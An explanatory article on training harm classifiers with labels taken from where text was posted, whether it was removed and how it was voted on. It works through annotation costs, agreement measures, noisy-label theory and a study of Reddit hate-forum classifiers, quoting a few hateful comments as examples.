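# Labelling harmful text by where it was posted, whether it was removed and how it was voted on

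## What does it mean to label text by where it came from?

A harm classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The people who build it decide what counts as harmful, such as hate speech, threats, descriptions of sexual abuse or false news. Social media companies run classifiers on new posts to decide which ones a moderator should look at. AI companies run them on a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, and on the huge collections of text that chatbots learn from.

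The builders of such a program collect thousands of texts, label each one as, for example, "harmful" or "harmless", and let an algorithm adjust the program until its scores match the labels. They then test it on a second batch of labelled texts that weren't used in training. A list of forbidden words would be simpler, but it misses hostility in ordinary words and flags innocent talk on the same subject. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compared a Reddit forum that mocked fat people with one whose members help each other lose weight, and found that thirteen of the fifteen most characteristic words were the same in both.

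### What it costs to have people read

Labels usually come from paid readers. A *hand label* is a judgement by a person who read the individual text and followed written instructions. A single hand label is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for online crowdworkers to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, or about eight cents a comment. Language models now do such work for far less.

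Labelling costs more because harmful text is rare. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) hired 36 native speakers, at $5 to $24 an hour, to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people reading each tweet. They estimated that 0.29% of that day's tweets were hateful. At that rate, finding a thousand hateful tweets by random sampling would mean labelling about 345,000, which would cost nearly $29,000 at the TikTok price. Searching for slurs first would reduce the number of tweets to label, but would find mainly hateful tweets that contain slurs.

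False news takes even longer to label, because an expert has to check each article's claims. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) pointed out in *NELA-GT-2018* that by the time the experts finish, the articles they have labelled cover topics that are no longer in the news.

Labelling harmful text by reading it can also harm the readers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose Kenyan staff labelled passages on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for a toxicity detector. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers said their load was 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift; Sama said it was 70 and gave a higher range of pay. All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and Sama ended the work eight months early. Three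 years later, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) still described Kenyan data workers as underpaid.

Surveys of moderators gave similar results to these interviews. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 paid moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4%. Those who were exposed to distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those exposed to it weekly or monthly. This kind of survey cannot show that the material caused the distress, and moderators' work differs somewhat from annotators' work. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, found no research on the wellbeing of annotators. They expect annotators to fare worse, because annotators must read every item closely enough to classify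 it.

### Labels that a platform has already produced

Most online text has a record of where it was posted, whether moderators removed it and how readers voted on it. A *provenance label* comes from that record, not from someone reading the text to label it. Training a classifier on imperfect labels that are easy to collect, such as these, instead of individually checked ones, is called *weak supervision*. There are four kinds of provenance label to distinguish.

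A *forum label* marks every post in a community as harmful, or as harmless, because of the community's character. Saleem and colleagues built the first hate speech classifiers trained on such labels. They reasoned that a group which gathers to degrade other people defines itself by the way it talks, so its posts can serve as examples of hateful speech. They collected 1.58 million comments from a forum that mocked fat people, nearly three times as many texts as the 36 annotators of the Twitter study labelled.

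A *publisher label* gives every article the reliability rating of the site that published it. Nørregaard and colleagues gathered 713,534 articles from 194 news outlets and looked the outlets up on eight assessment sites, including NewsGuard, where journalists grade news sites for credibility and transparency. The researchers found a rating or other assessment for 154 of the outlets. Once an outlet has a rating, everything it publishes has a label, including new articles.

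A *removal label* marks a text as harmful if moderators took it down and as harmless if it stayed up. To assign these labels, researchers copy posts soon after they appear and later check which are gone. This check may not show who removed a post. When Tonneau and colleagues went back after five months to the tweets they had collected, they could tell when Twitter had suspended an account, but not whether Twitter or the author had deleted an individual tweet.

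A *vote label* is calculated from upvotes, downvotes or other user ratings. The dataset's builders must choose the formula. For instance, they might label every comment with a negative total as harmful, or only the lowest-scoring tenth in each forum, and these two rules will label many comments differently.

### One comment, several answers

Imagine a forum whose members meet to complain about the immigrants in their town. One of them writes, "The new bakery on Mill Street is theirs as well. Give it a year." The comment has forty upvotes, and the moderators have never acted on it.

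A forum label marks the comment as harmful, like everything else posted on the forum. A removal label marks it as harmless because it is still up, and a vote label does the same because forty people liked it. A publisher label does not apply to a forum comment. But if the town's newspaper, which has a good reliability rating, quotes the comment in an article about the forum, a publisher label marks the article as reliable. That rating reflects the newspaper's accuracy and does not show whether the remark about the bakery is a sneer or a threat.

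These answers conflict because "harmful" is being used for several different facts. A label might record that a text is harmful in the sense that it attacks, endangers or misleads somebody. It might instead record that the text broke a local rule, or that its readers didn't want it. A recipe posted in a forum for cat photographs breaks the rules there, and a polite correction in a fan club can collect fifty downvotes, but neither hurts anybody. In the immigrant-hating forum, contempt for immigrants breaks no rule and pleases the audience, so the bakery comment's forty upvotes and the moderators' failure to remove it are not much evidence that it is harmless.

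Removal shows at best that a comment broke a rule, and votes show how well readers received it. A forum label records only where the comment was posted, so anyone who uses it to judge the comment assumes that it resembles others in that forum. The only way to test this assumption is to have people read a sample of comments and compare their judgements with the labels.

### Measuring the match

In an invented example, annotators label 1,000 comments by hand, and a researcher compares their labels with the provenance labels of the same comments.

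| | Hand label: harmful | Hand label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance label: harmful | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Provenance label: harmless | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The provenance label flags 150 comments and 60 of them are harmful, so precision is 40% and the other 90 are harmless comments labelled as harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the label flags. It flags 60 of the 100 harmful comments, so recall is 60% and the other 40 are left among the comments treated as harmless. Both measures also apply to a classifier's flags.

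Most classifiers give a score, though, and a text is flagged if its score is above a chosen cut-off. *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") measures performance without a cut-off. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 48,600 of them only the harmful comment has a flag, in 3,600 only the harmless one does, and the remaining 37,800 are ties. The AUC is therefore (48,600 + 18,900) / 90,000 = 0.75.

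AUC can look acceptable while precision is very low. If harmful comments were ten times rarer, with 10 in the 1,000, and nothing else about the label changed, it would flag 6 harmful comments and 99 harmless ones. Precision would drop below 6%, but AUC would still be 0.75. Something like this happens on real platforms. When Tonneau and colleagues ran existing hate speech classifiers over their tweets, no cut-off gave both high precision and high recall, yet about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Such a ranking is useful to a moderator with time to read the top of the list, but it is a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

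*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the table, the two labels agree on 870 of 1,000 comments. Most comments are harmless under both, so two unrelated labels with the same totals would still be expected to agree 78% of the time (0.10 × 0.15 on "harmful" plus 0.90 × 0.85 on "harmless"). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been, which here is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. An annotator who marked every comment harmless would agree with the hand labels 90% of the time and get a kappa of zero.

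Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of pictures, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works with more than two annotators, was only 0.562. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of their TikTok comments. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3%, only slightly more than the raw agreement in the table above, but kappa was 0.73. The two categories were closer in size in this sample, so chance would have produced agreement on only about 57% of the comments.

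### The yardstick bends too

All of these measures treat the hand label as the right answer, but people who read hate speech for a living often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the individual judgements behind HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators sorted posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about severity, choosing between "hate speech" and "offensive". In the rest, at least one annotator labelled the post normal.

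Training does not eliminate disagreement between annotators. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators apply Twitter's own policy, and their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Clearer questions seem to help. Hakimi and colleagues first asked for a single verdict on each comment, and agreement on the same measure was 0.175. They then asked two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively, and alpha in the next trial was 0.49. Agreement also depends on which texts are included. Across the African-language datasets in *AfriHate* (2025), it ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 and was highest in two languages for which the team had selected only tweets that already looked abusive.

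Some of the disagreement comes from differences between readers, and some from how hate speech is defined. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) reviewed research linking people's judgements of hate speech to their gender, ethnicity, racial attitudes and the value they place on free speech. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled posts from existing datasets, and the new labels generally agreed poorly with the old ones, partly because the earlier teams had defined hate speech differently.

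So a provenance label with a kappa of 0.41 against hand labels is less weak than it looks, since trained annotators reach about 0.50 with each other. But *label noise*, the disagreement between the label a text has and the label it should have, behaves differently in hand labels and provenance labels. Adding annotators can cancel out some individual mistakes and quirks. In the TikTok study, pairs of crowdworkers had an average kappa of only 0.47 with each other, compared with 0.73 between the expert and their majority verdict. Adding posts from the same forum does not improve a forum label in this way, because every post gets its label for the same reason, and if that reason is bad for one kind of post, it is bad for all posts of that kind.

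### What people do with the labels

How much labelling errors matter depends on how the labels are used. A detector can learn something from training labels that are often wrong, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. Saleem and colleagues also proposed using forum labels to test detectors. Errors are a bigger problem there, because a detector that correctly passes a harmless post from a hateful forum is marked wrong.

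The third use is sorting text for training language models. A developer can drop whole sites and forums, or train a classifier on provenance labels and drop whatever it flags. There is too much text to label by hand. Perrigo wrote that hundreds of people would have needed decades to go through the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A wrong label may cause a harmless page to be dropped without anyone having read it.

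## When can a source label stand in for a harm label?

Forum labels and publisher labels are both *source labels*, because every text from one source gets the same label. They can be wrong about most of a forum's posts and still train a detector that ranks posts correctly by harm. This works if harmful posts read the same way in both forums, and harmless posts do too. Some algebra shows why, and what goes wrong when a forum's harmless posts have their own topic. The example uses forums, but the same argument applies to unreliable and reliable publishers.

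### Two forums as two mixtures

Suppose a researcher collects posts from two forums. Forum A is the one where people complain about immigrants, and forum B is the same town's general noticeboard. A share *a* of A's posts are harmful, and a smaller share *b* of B's. Write h(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post has the text x, and g(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen harmless post does. If h and g are the same in both forums, the probability of finding the text x in each forum is:

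p_A(x) = a·h(x) + (1 − a)·g(x)

p_B(x) = b·h(x) + (1 − b)·g(x)

The researcher labels every post from A "harmful" and every post from B "harmless", and trains a classifier on equal numbers of each. The labels contain no information except which forum a post came from, so the best possible classifier estimates the chance that a text came from A:

score(x) = p_A(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x))

Now let r = h(x)/g(x), which is how many times likelier the text is among harmful posts than among harmless ones. Dividing everything by g(x) gives:

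score = (a·r + 1 − a) / ((a + b)·r + 2 − a − b)

If a is larger than b, this score rises whenever r rises. The classifier therefore ranks posts in the same order as an ideal classifier trained on correct harm labels.

If a = 0.25 and b = 0.02, a plainly harmful post, with wording that never occurs in harmless posts, scores 0.25/0.27, or about 0.93. A plainly harmless post has r = 0 and scores 0.75/1.73, or about 0.43. A borderline post that is five times as likely among harmful posts as among harmless ones scores about 0.65. The scores rank the three posts correctly, even though three quarters of A's labels are wrong. The wrong labels do little damage because the same kinds of harmless post also appear in B, where they get the right label. Plainly harmful posts are 12.5 times as common in A as in B, and the forums differ in no other way.

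Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, proved this in general for *mutual contamination*, where each of two samples contains some of the other class. They were trying to tell neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, and no laboratory source gives a pure sample of neutrons. The proof requires that the two contamination rates add up to less than 1, and here they are 0.75 and 0.02, which add up to 0.77. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, reached the same result for particle collisions and learned only afterwards that it was equivalent to earlier work on noisy labels.

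The guarantee holds for an ideal classifier with unlimited data. With real data, wrong labels can make the classifier less accurate. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) derived a limit on how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one. Contamination multiplies that limit by 1/(a − b), which is about 4.3 in the example. If harm were nearly as common in forum B as in forum A, the researcher would need an enormous number of posts to train a useful classifier.

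### The right order, but the wrong numbers

The borderline post, which scores 0.65, has about a 63% chance of being harmful if it appeared in forum A but only a 9% chance if it appeared in forum B, because harm is much rarer there. The score therefore can't be read as the probability of harm. To flag only posts that are more likely harmful than not, a moderator would need a cut-off of 0.59 in forum A and 0.87 in forum B. Blanchard and colleagues give a formula for moving the cut-off, but it requires the values of a and b, which the source labels don't provide.

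Menon and colleagues found that AUC and *balanced error*, the average of the share of harmful posts missed and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, avoid this problem. If h and g are shared, the detector that does best on forum labels by either measure also does best on harm labels by that measure. The paper gives strong evidence that these are essentially the only measures with this property, which precision lacks.

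Metodiev and colleagues describe a way to recover the missing numbers from small samples whose composition is known. Suppose people have read a random sample from each forum and found that a is 0.25 and b is 0.02. A detector then flags 24% of A's posts and 5% of B's. Let t be the share of harmful posts that it flags and f the share of harmless ones:

0.24 = 0.25t + 0.75f

0.05 = 0.02t + 0.98f

The solution is t = 0.86 and f = 0.03, so the detector finds 86% of harmful posts and wrongly flags about 3% of harmless ones. This calculation also relies on h and g being the same in both forums.

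### When the forums differ in topic

In practice, harmless posts in an anti-immigrant forum are often about immigration, while harmless posts on a town noticeboard are about bins and lost cats. Suppose the word "visa" is ten times as common in A's harmless posts as in B's, and somebody asks, "How long does a visa renewal take now?" Nothing in this post suggests harm, so h(x) is zero and only the harmless part of each mixture matters. The score is:

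(0.75 × 10) / (0.75 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.88

| Post | Score |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.93 |
| Harmless question about a visa | 0.88 |
| Borderline, five times likelier among harmful posts | 0.65 |
| Harmless, with no topic word | 0.43 |

The visa question ranks well above the borderline post. If "visa" were more than about 16 times as common in A's harmless posts, the question would rank above posts that are certainly harmful. Collecting more posts from the same two forums would not help, because the classifier was trained to predict where a post came from, and 0.88 is the correct prediction.

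Style can cause the opposite error, giving a harmful post too low a score. If B's members express contempt politely, some hateful phrases may be ten times as common among B's harmful posts as among A's. A post with such a phrase then scores 0.56 instead of 0.93, which ranks it below both the visa question and the borderline post.

Physicists who use this method have the same concern. *Boosting mono-jet searches with model-agnostic machine learning*, a 2022 paper on searching for new particles, notes that a classifier trained on two mixtures responds to every difference between them in the features it receives. If the mixtures can differ only in their share of new particles, and neither contains any, the classifier can do no better than guess. An equivalent test for text would use two forums with no harmful posts, one about cats and one about cookery. Any competent classifier would easily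 tell them apart, which would be impossible if g were the same in both.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes this assumption. Its method trains a classifier on two unlabelled collections with different shares of positives, as in the forum problem. Harmful and harmless text can look different where the classifier will be used than in the training data, if the researcher can also get two small collections from there. But h and g must still match within each pair of collections, and the researcher must know the shares of positives. The method would help a detector trained on 2020 posts cope with 2026 posts, but it would not correct the score of the visa question.

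*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) uses many sources and allows a fraction of them to violate the shared-text assumption. This could protect against a few odd forums in a large collection. But the method needs labelled examples from each source, and it would not help if users of every hateful forum in the collection discussed immigration.

### Random mistakes and patterned ones

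A label error is *random* if its chance depends only on whether the text is really harmful, and *text-dependent* if it also depends on what the text says. When h and g are shared, forum labels have random errors. In the pooled sample, every harmless post has a 43% chance of being labelled "harmful", and every harmful post a 7% chance of being labelled "harmless". The topic word makes the errors text-dependent, and the visa question has an 88% chance of being mislabelled.

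*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studied how much label errors can depend on the text before they mislead a classifier. The best yes-or-no classifier is unchanged if the chance of error, which may vary from text to text, is always below one half and is the same whether the text is harmful or not. Forum labels don't meet this condition even in the ideal case, where the two error rates are 43% and 7%. For ranking, the paper found no general guarantee, but it proved one for errors that are most frequent on the hardest cases and satisfy a further technical condition. Being most frequent on the hardest cases reasonably describes the errors of human annotators, who hesitate over ambiguous posts, but not those of forum labels, which are wrong on the visa question even though no annotator would find it difficult.

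Label errors can lower a classifier's accuracy much more when they depend on the text than when they are random. Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, tested this on news articles sorted into four topics. With correct training labels, one of their neural networks classified 92.5% of test articles correctly. When they randomized the labels of 20% of training articles, chosen at random, accuracy was still 91.3%. When they instead randomized labels only for articles containing "AP" or "Reuters", the names of two news agencies, accuracy fell to 75.7%, although this affected slightly fewer articles (18.6%).

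The difference was not always so large. On a smaller set of questions, Garg and colleagues artificially replaced some labels with random ones, choosing either questions at random or only those with "How" or "What". At the 10% noise level, the patterned errors did no more harm than the random ones. At 50%, one network's accuracy fell to 77.6% with random errors and 52% with patterned ones, while another's fell to 77.6% and 71.8%. Forum labels may well do more damage because they are wrong in the same way for every harmless post about visas.

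An experiment with images suggests that this damage falls mainly on the kind of example that was badly labelled. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) smudged 10% of their training images and randomized the labels of those images. Accuracy on a test set with the same share of smudged images dropped from over 82% to under 75%. This is roughly the drop we would expect if the network guessed on smudged images and did as well as before on clean ones. If labels are similarly unreliable for posts about visas, a detector could perform well overall and still be useless on those posts.

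A better training algorithm can only partly correct this. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, text-dependent label errors set a minimum error rate that grows with the amount of noise. *Label Noise* (2024) finds that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best worst-case strategy. Doing much better requires other information, such as hand labels or knowledge of how the errors arose. Topic and style differences are therefore a more serious problem than a high rate of random error, which a researcher can largely overcome by collecting more posts.

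### Noticed, then removed

Removal labels have a different kind of error, since a comment may have stayed up only because no moderator looked at it. The natural theory for them is *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Removed comments are the known positives, and comments that stayed up are unlabelled.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assumed that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, so each positive has the same chance *c* of being labelled. They proved that a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples then gives scores equal to *c* times the true probability of being positive, which are too low but rank the examples correctly. They worked with an incomplete database of proteins, where a protein that is missing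 may still belong.

For comments, it helps to split the chance of removal into two steps:

P(removed | x) = P(noticed | x) × P(removed | noticed, x)

Suppose moderators notice 40% of comments, whatever the comments say. They remove 90% of the harmful ones that they notice and never remove a harmless one. Then:

P(removed | x) = 0.4 × 0.9 × P(harmful | x) = 0.36 × P(harmful | x)

Moderators leave up 64% of harmful comments, which are then labelled "harmless". But a comment that is 80% likely to be harmful has a higher chance of removal (29%) than one that is 10% likely to be harmful (3.6%), so a classifier trained on these labels would still rank comments correctly by harm.

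This result can fail at either step. Moderators who remove harmless recipes from a cat forum break the second step, and differences in popularity break the first. Suppose moderators notice 90% of comments in busy football threads and 10% in quiet local history threads, and remove 90% of the harmful comments they notice and no harmless ones. A football comment that is 30% likely to be harmful then has a 24% chance of removal (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3), while a history comment that is 95% likely to be harmful has a chance of under 9%. The less harmful comment is more likely to be removed whenever the ratio in attention is larger than the ratio in harm, and here attention differs ninefold and harm only about threefold.

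Uneven attention does not always distort the ranking. If moderators sleep at night, but comments written at night read just like those written by day, every text has the same chance of being noticed and the ranking is not distorted. Uneven attention to football comments does distort it, because the classifier can recognise those comments from their text.

If readers mostly report the worst comments, more harmful comments are more likely to be noticed, and the ranking is still correct. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, includes this case, in which clearer positives are more likely to be labelled. But if an organised group reports its political opponents, the labels partly reflect politics. If a word filter sends comments to the moderators, the classifier learns the filter's word list. Downvotes work similarly, since readers can only downvote comments they see.

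Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, extended the theory to positives with unequal chances of getting a label. They compare the problem to medical records, which list a disease only if the patient went to a doctor. If the chance for each text is known, the correction is simple. A removed comment that had a one in ten chance of removal gets ten times the weight, because it stands for ten harmful comments, nine of which are still up. A second adjustment keeps those nine from counting as harmless.

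Usually nobody knows these chances, and they cannot be estimated from removal records alone. A kind of comment that moderators rarely remove might be rarely harmful or rarely noticed, and the removal record would look the same either way. Bekker and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, for instance that moderators' attention depends only on a few features, such as how busy the thread is. According to both Bekker and colleagues and *PUe* (2026), which adapts their method to neural networks, estimates that are too low are likely to make the classifier more biased, because each removed comment then gets too much weight.

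In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) avoid guessing at the labelling process by using a confidence score for each known positive, such as the share of annotators who called it positive. Dividing a comment's chance of removal by its chance of being harmful gives the chance that moderators remove a harmful comment of that kind. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the comments correctly.

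Even this method works only if every kind of harmful comment has some chance of being removed. The comment about the bakery on Mill Street had none, because its forum had no rule against contempt for immigrants. Weighting the removed comments differently cannot make up for a kind of harm that never appears among them.

### Why a test set labelled by source hides the problem

Testing the detector on new posts from forums A and B will not reveal these errors if the test posts are also labelled by forum. The visa question would still be labelled harmful, so flagging it would be scored as correct.

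The test can even prefer a worse detector. Menon and colleagues showed in their 2015 paper how contamination shrinks AUC when h and g are shared:

AUC on forum labels = 0.5 + (a − b) × (AUC on harm − 0.5)

With a = 0.25 and b = 0.02, a detector that identifies harm perfectly scores 0.615 on forum labels. If "visa" appears in 50% of A's posts and 5% of B's, whether or not the posts are harmful, a program that flags every post containing "visa" scores 0.725. A researcher who trusted the forum labels would choose this program over the perfect detector, even though it is no better than guessing at identifying harmful posts within either forum.

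In principle, a score above 0.615 is a sign that the forums differ in something besides harm. But the researcher can only know that 0.615 is the limit after people have read enough posts to estimate a and b. Without those estimates, a high score looks like a good result. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two contaminated samples always fit many different explanations, including one with no contamination. For the forums, this would mean that everything in A is harmful and everything in B is harmless, and forum labels cannot rule that out, however many posts the researcher collects.

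A *source split*, in which no forum appears in both the training and the test data, is a stricter test. It exposes a detector that has learned one forum's nicknames and in-jokes, but it would not expose the visa problem if the hateful forums in the test data also discuss immigration. Removal labels have the same weakness, since a detector that has learned which topics draw moderators' attention will predict new removals well.

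The visa program would fail a test on a random sample of posts from a single forum that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. All the posts would have the same source label, so recognising the forum would not help. The visa program's AUC would be about 0.5, and the perfect detector's would be 1.

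## How well do classifiers trained on hateful forums detect hate?

Classifiers trained on hateful forums are good at recognising comments from those forums, and fairly good at recognising comments from similar forums on other sites. It is harder to tell whether they recognise hate, because the study that introduced the method also used forum labels for testing. When later researchers tested such classifiers on comments labelled by hand, the results ranged from worse than chance to better than a classifier trained on hand labels.

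### Three forums on Reddit

Saleem and colleagues picked three groups that Reddit users often attacked. For each group, they found the most active hateful forum and the most active support forum, where members of the group and their allies talk to each other.

| Target | Hateful forum | Comments | Support forum | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | CoonTown | 350,851 | racism | 9,778 |
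| Fat people | FatPeopleHate | 1,577,681 | loseit | 658,515 |
| Women | TheRedPill | 51,504 | TwoXChromosomes | 66,390 |

They labelled every comment from a hateful forum as hateful and an equal number of random Reddit comments as harmless. They trained classifiers on these comments with three standard algorithms that predate today's language models. The classifiers score a comment by its words, regardless of their order, and give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The classifiers labelled 77% to 81% of new comments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

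For comparison, Saleem and colleagues trained other classifiers on comments selected by keyword. They extracted 30 characteristic words from each hateful forum, then collected 50,000 Reddit comments that contained at least one of these words and 50,000 that contained none. They tried three ways of choosing the words, and the resulting classifiers labelled 53% to 70% of the test comments correctly. The comparison favours the forum-trained classifiers, because the test was to recognise comments from the forum and the keyword classifiers had not been trained on any.

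Random comments are also an easy contrast, because few of them are about race or weight. Support forums are a closer match, since they discuss the same subjects as hateful ones. The hateful and support forums about women shared ten of their fifteen most characteristic words, and the overlap was larger for weight and smaller for race. Accuracy still hardly changed when support forums supplied the harmless comments. It was 79% to 80% for race and 83% to 85% for weight, even though the two forums about weight had the most similar vocabulary.

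This result shows that the classifiers had learned more than the topic, but it doesn't show that they had learned to recognise hate. People who are trying to lose weight write about their own meals and progress, and a classifier can learn to recognise such posts without learning to recognise hateful ones.

The two-forum model from the previous section gives a rough check on the 81% accuracy. Suppose a share *a* of CoonTown's comments are hateful, and a share *b* of the random ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a perfect hate detector would agree with the forum labels on 0.5 + (a − b)/2 of the comments. A classifier that responded only to hate could therefore reach 81% only if the hateful share were at least 62 percentage points higher in CoonTown than in the random sample. Saleem and colleagues didn't estimate the hateful share, but accepted that some of the forum's content was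 probably "non-hateful chatter". If the difference was smaller than 62 points, some of the accuracy came from something other than hate.

### Similar forums on other sites

Saleem and colleagues then tested their Reddit classifiers on other websites. One was Voat, a Reddit competitor with its own forums called CoonTown, fatpeoplehate and TheRedPill. On Voat, the classifiers labelled 74% to 82% of comments correctly, about the same share as on Reddit.

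This result rules out a classifier that had learned only Reddit's quirks, but the Voat test is not very demanding. Saleem and colleagues chose Voat because its users were similar to Reddit's, and the forums had the same names and purposes on both sites. A classifier that had learned CoonTown's slang and running jokes would probably still recognise them on Voat.

Separate web forums were a better test. The classifiers were 82% accurate on a forum that attacked Black people and 77% accurate on one hostile to women. Saleem and colleagues found no large forum about fat people. The harmless comments came from a general discussion board on a third site, so differences between the websites may have helped the classifiers.

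On the racist web forum, the forum-trained classifier was far better than the keyword-trained ones, which scored 57% to 66%. It had no advantage on the forum hostile to women, because the keyword-trained classifiers scored 77% to 79% there. Saleem and colleagues warned against expecting similar results on Twitter or Facebook, where posts are shorter and have less context.

### Hatred of one group and hatred of another

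When Saleem and colleagues trained classifiers on one hateful forum and tested them on another with a different target, accuracy was only 51% to 60%. The classifiers had not learned to recognise hateful speech in general. The one trained on CoonTown, for instance, recognised just 26% of the comments from FatPeopleHate.

Classifiers trained on hand labels also do poorly on targets they weren't trained on, so this failure isn't enough to show that forum labels teach a classifier to spot talk about race or weight rather than hate. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined four hand-labelled datasets and sorted the hate speech by target, such as women, Muslims and Arabs, or Jews. They trained a classifier on each target and tested it on every target. They measured performance with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only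 when both are high. F1 was often over 0.70 when the training and test targets were the same, and under 0.40 when they were different.

Yoder and colleagues found that classifiers transferred better between groups of the same type, such as two ethnic groups, than between an ethnic group and a gender. Many of the words most typical of hate against a group came from stereotypes about it or from its history, so a classifier trained only on insults about weight could not learn them.

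So poor transfer between targets is not good evidence against forum labels in particular. It does limit their use, because a developer needs a hateful forum for each group the detector is meant to protect, and some groups may not be the target of one. No large web forum was devoted to attacking fat people, and there may be none for smaller minorities on Reddit either.

Newer detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar data. *HateBench* (2025) reported that a widely used toxicity detector performed markedly worse on datasets it had not been trained on, although detectors trained on several datasets generally did better. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) introduced a benchmark that includes target groups absent from the training data.

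### How Saleem and colleagues explained the errors

Saleem and colleagues read some of the comments that had been counted as errors for their CoonTown classifier. Most of the CoonTown comments it had passed as harmless were in fact harmless, such as a complaint that banning users by internet address doesn't work. A few attacked Jews instead of Black people, and a few were plainly racist comments it had missed. Among the comments it had flagged from elsewhere on Reddit, some were racist, but more were innocent. The researchers concluded that the classifier was probably better than its scores suggested.

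That conclusion takes into account the harmless CoonTown comments that the classifier passed, which count as errors under the forum labels. It doesn't take into account the harmless comments that the classifier flagged, which count as successes. Saleem and colleagues didn't say how many of these there were. They found "many" clearly hateful comments among those that their classifier caught and the keyword-trained one missed, but didn't say how many were not. The classifier's real performance could be higher or lower than reported.

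They used forum labels because hand labels would have been noisy as well as expensive. They cited an earlier study in which annotators of different races agreed on only 33% of the tweets they checked for racism.

Forum labels also capture hate that contains no slurs. The classifier caught one CoonTown comment that reads, "Are they going to burn their own town again? Yawn." It doesn't name its target, so a list of slurs would have missed it. An annotator who saw it on its own might also have missed the racism, which is clear to anyone who knows where it was posted. This is probably the best argument for forum labels. But the trained classifier uses only the words, so it gives the same sentence the same score when somebody writes it about football fans.

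Saleem and colleagues also argued that precision was a fair measure of their method, since hate should be rare outside the hateful forums. Logistic regression, one of their three algorithms, had a precision of 82% to 87%. But half of the comments in these tests came from hateful forums, and on a real platform the share would be tiny. The CoonTown classifier recognised 73% of the forum's comments and, as its precision implies, wrongly flagged about 11% of the random ones. With one CoonTown comment for every hundred others, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The researchers reported that early tests with as few as one hateful-forum comment in a thousand gave similar results to the balanced tests. Precision could only have stayed similar if the classifier wrongly flagged a far smaller share of the other comments in those early tests.

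### Hate or house style?

People who write in the same forum pick up each other's writing habits, and a classifier could use these to recognise the forum. Khalid and Srinivasan (2020), in *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities*, tested how recognisable these habits are. They collected comments from nine forums, covering politics, travel and television on each of Reddit, Voat and the anonymous message board 4chan. They measured 262 features of style, such as punctuation, verb forms, swearing and reading difficulty, and left out features that might reveal the topic.

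A classifier that used only these style features identified the right forum 96.08% of the time. One that used the words themselves was right 93.50% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The style classifier also worked within a single platform, identifying the right one of four Reddit forums about different sports 98.15% of the time. Six measures of readability alone were enough to identify the right one of the nine forums in 87% of cases.

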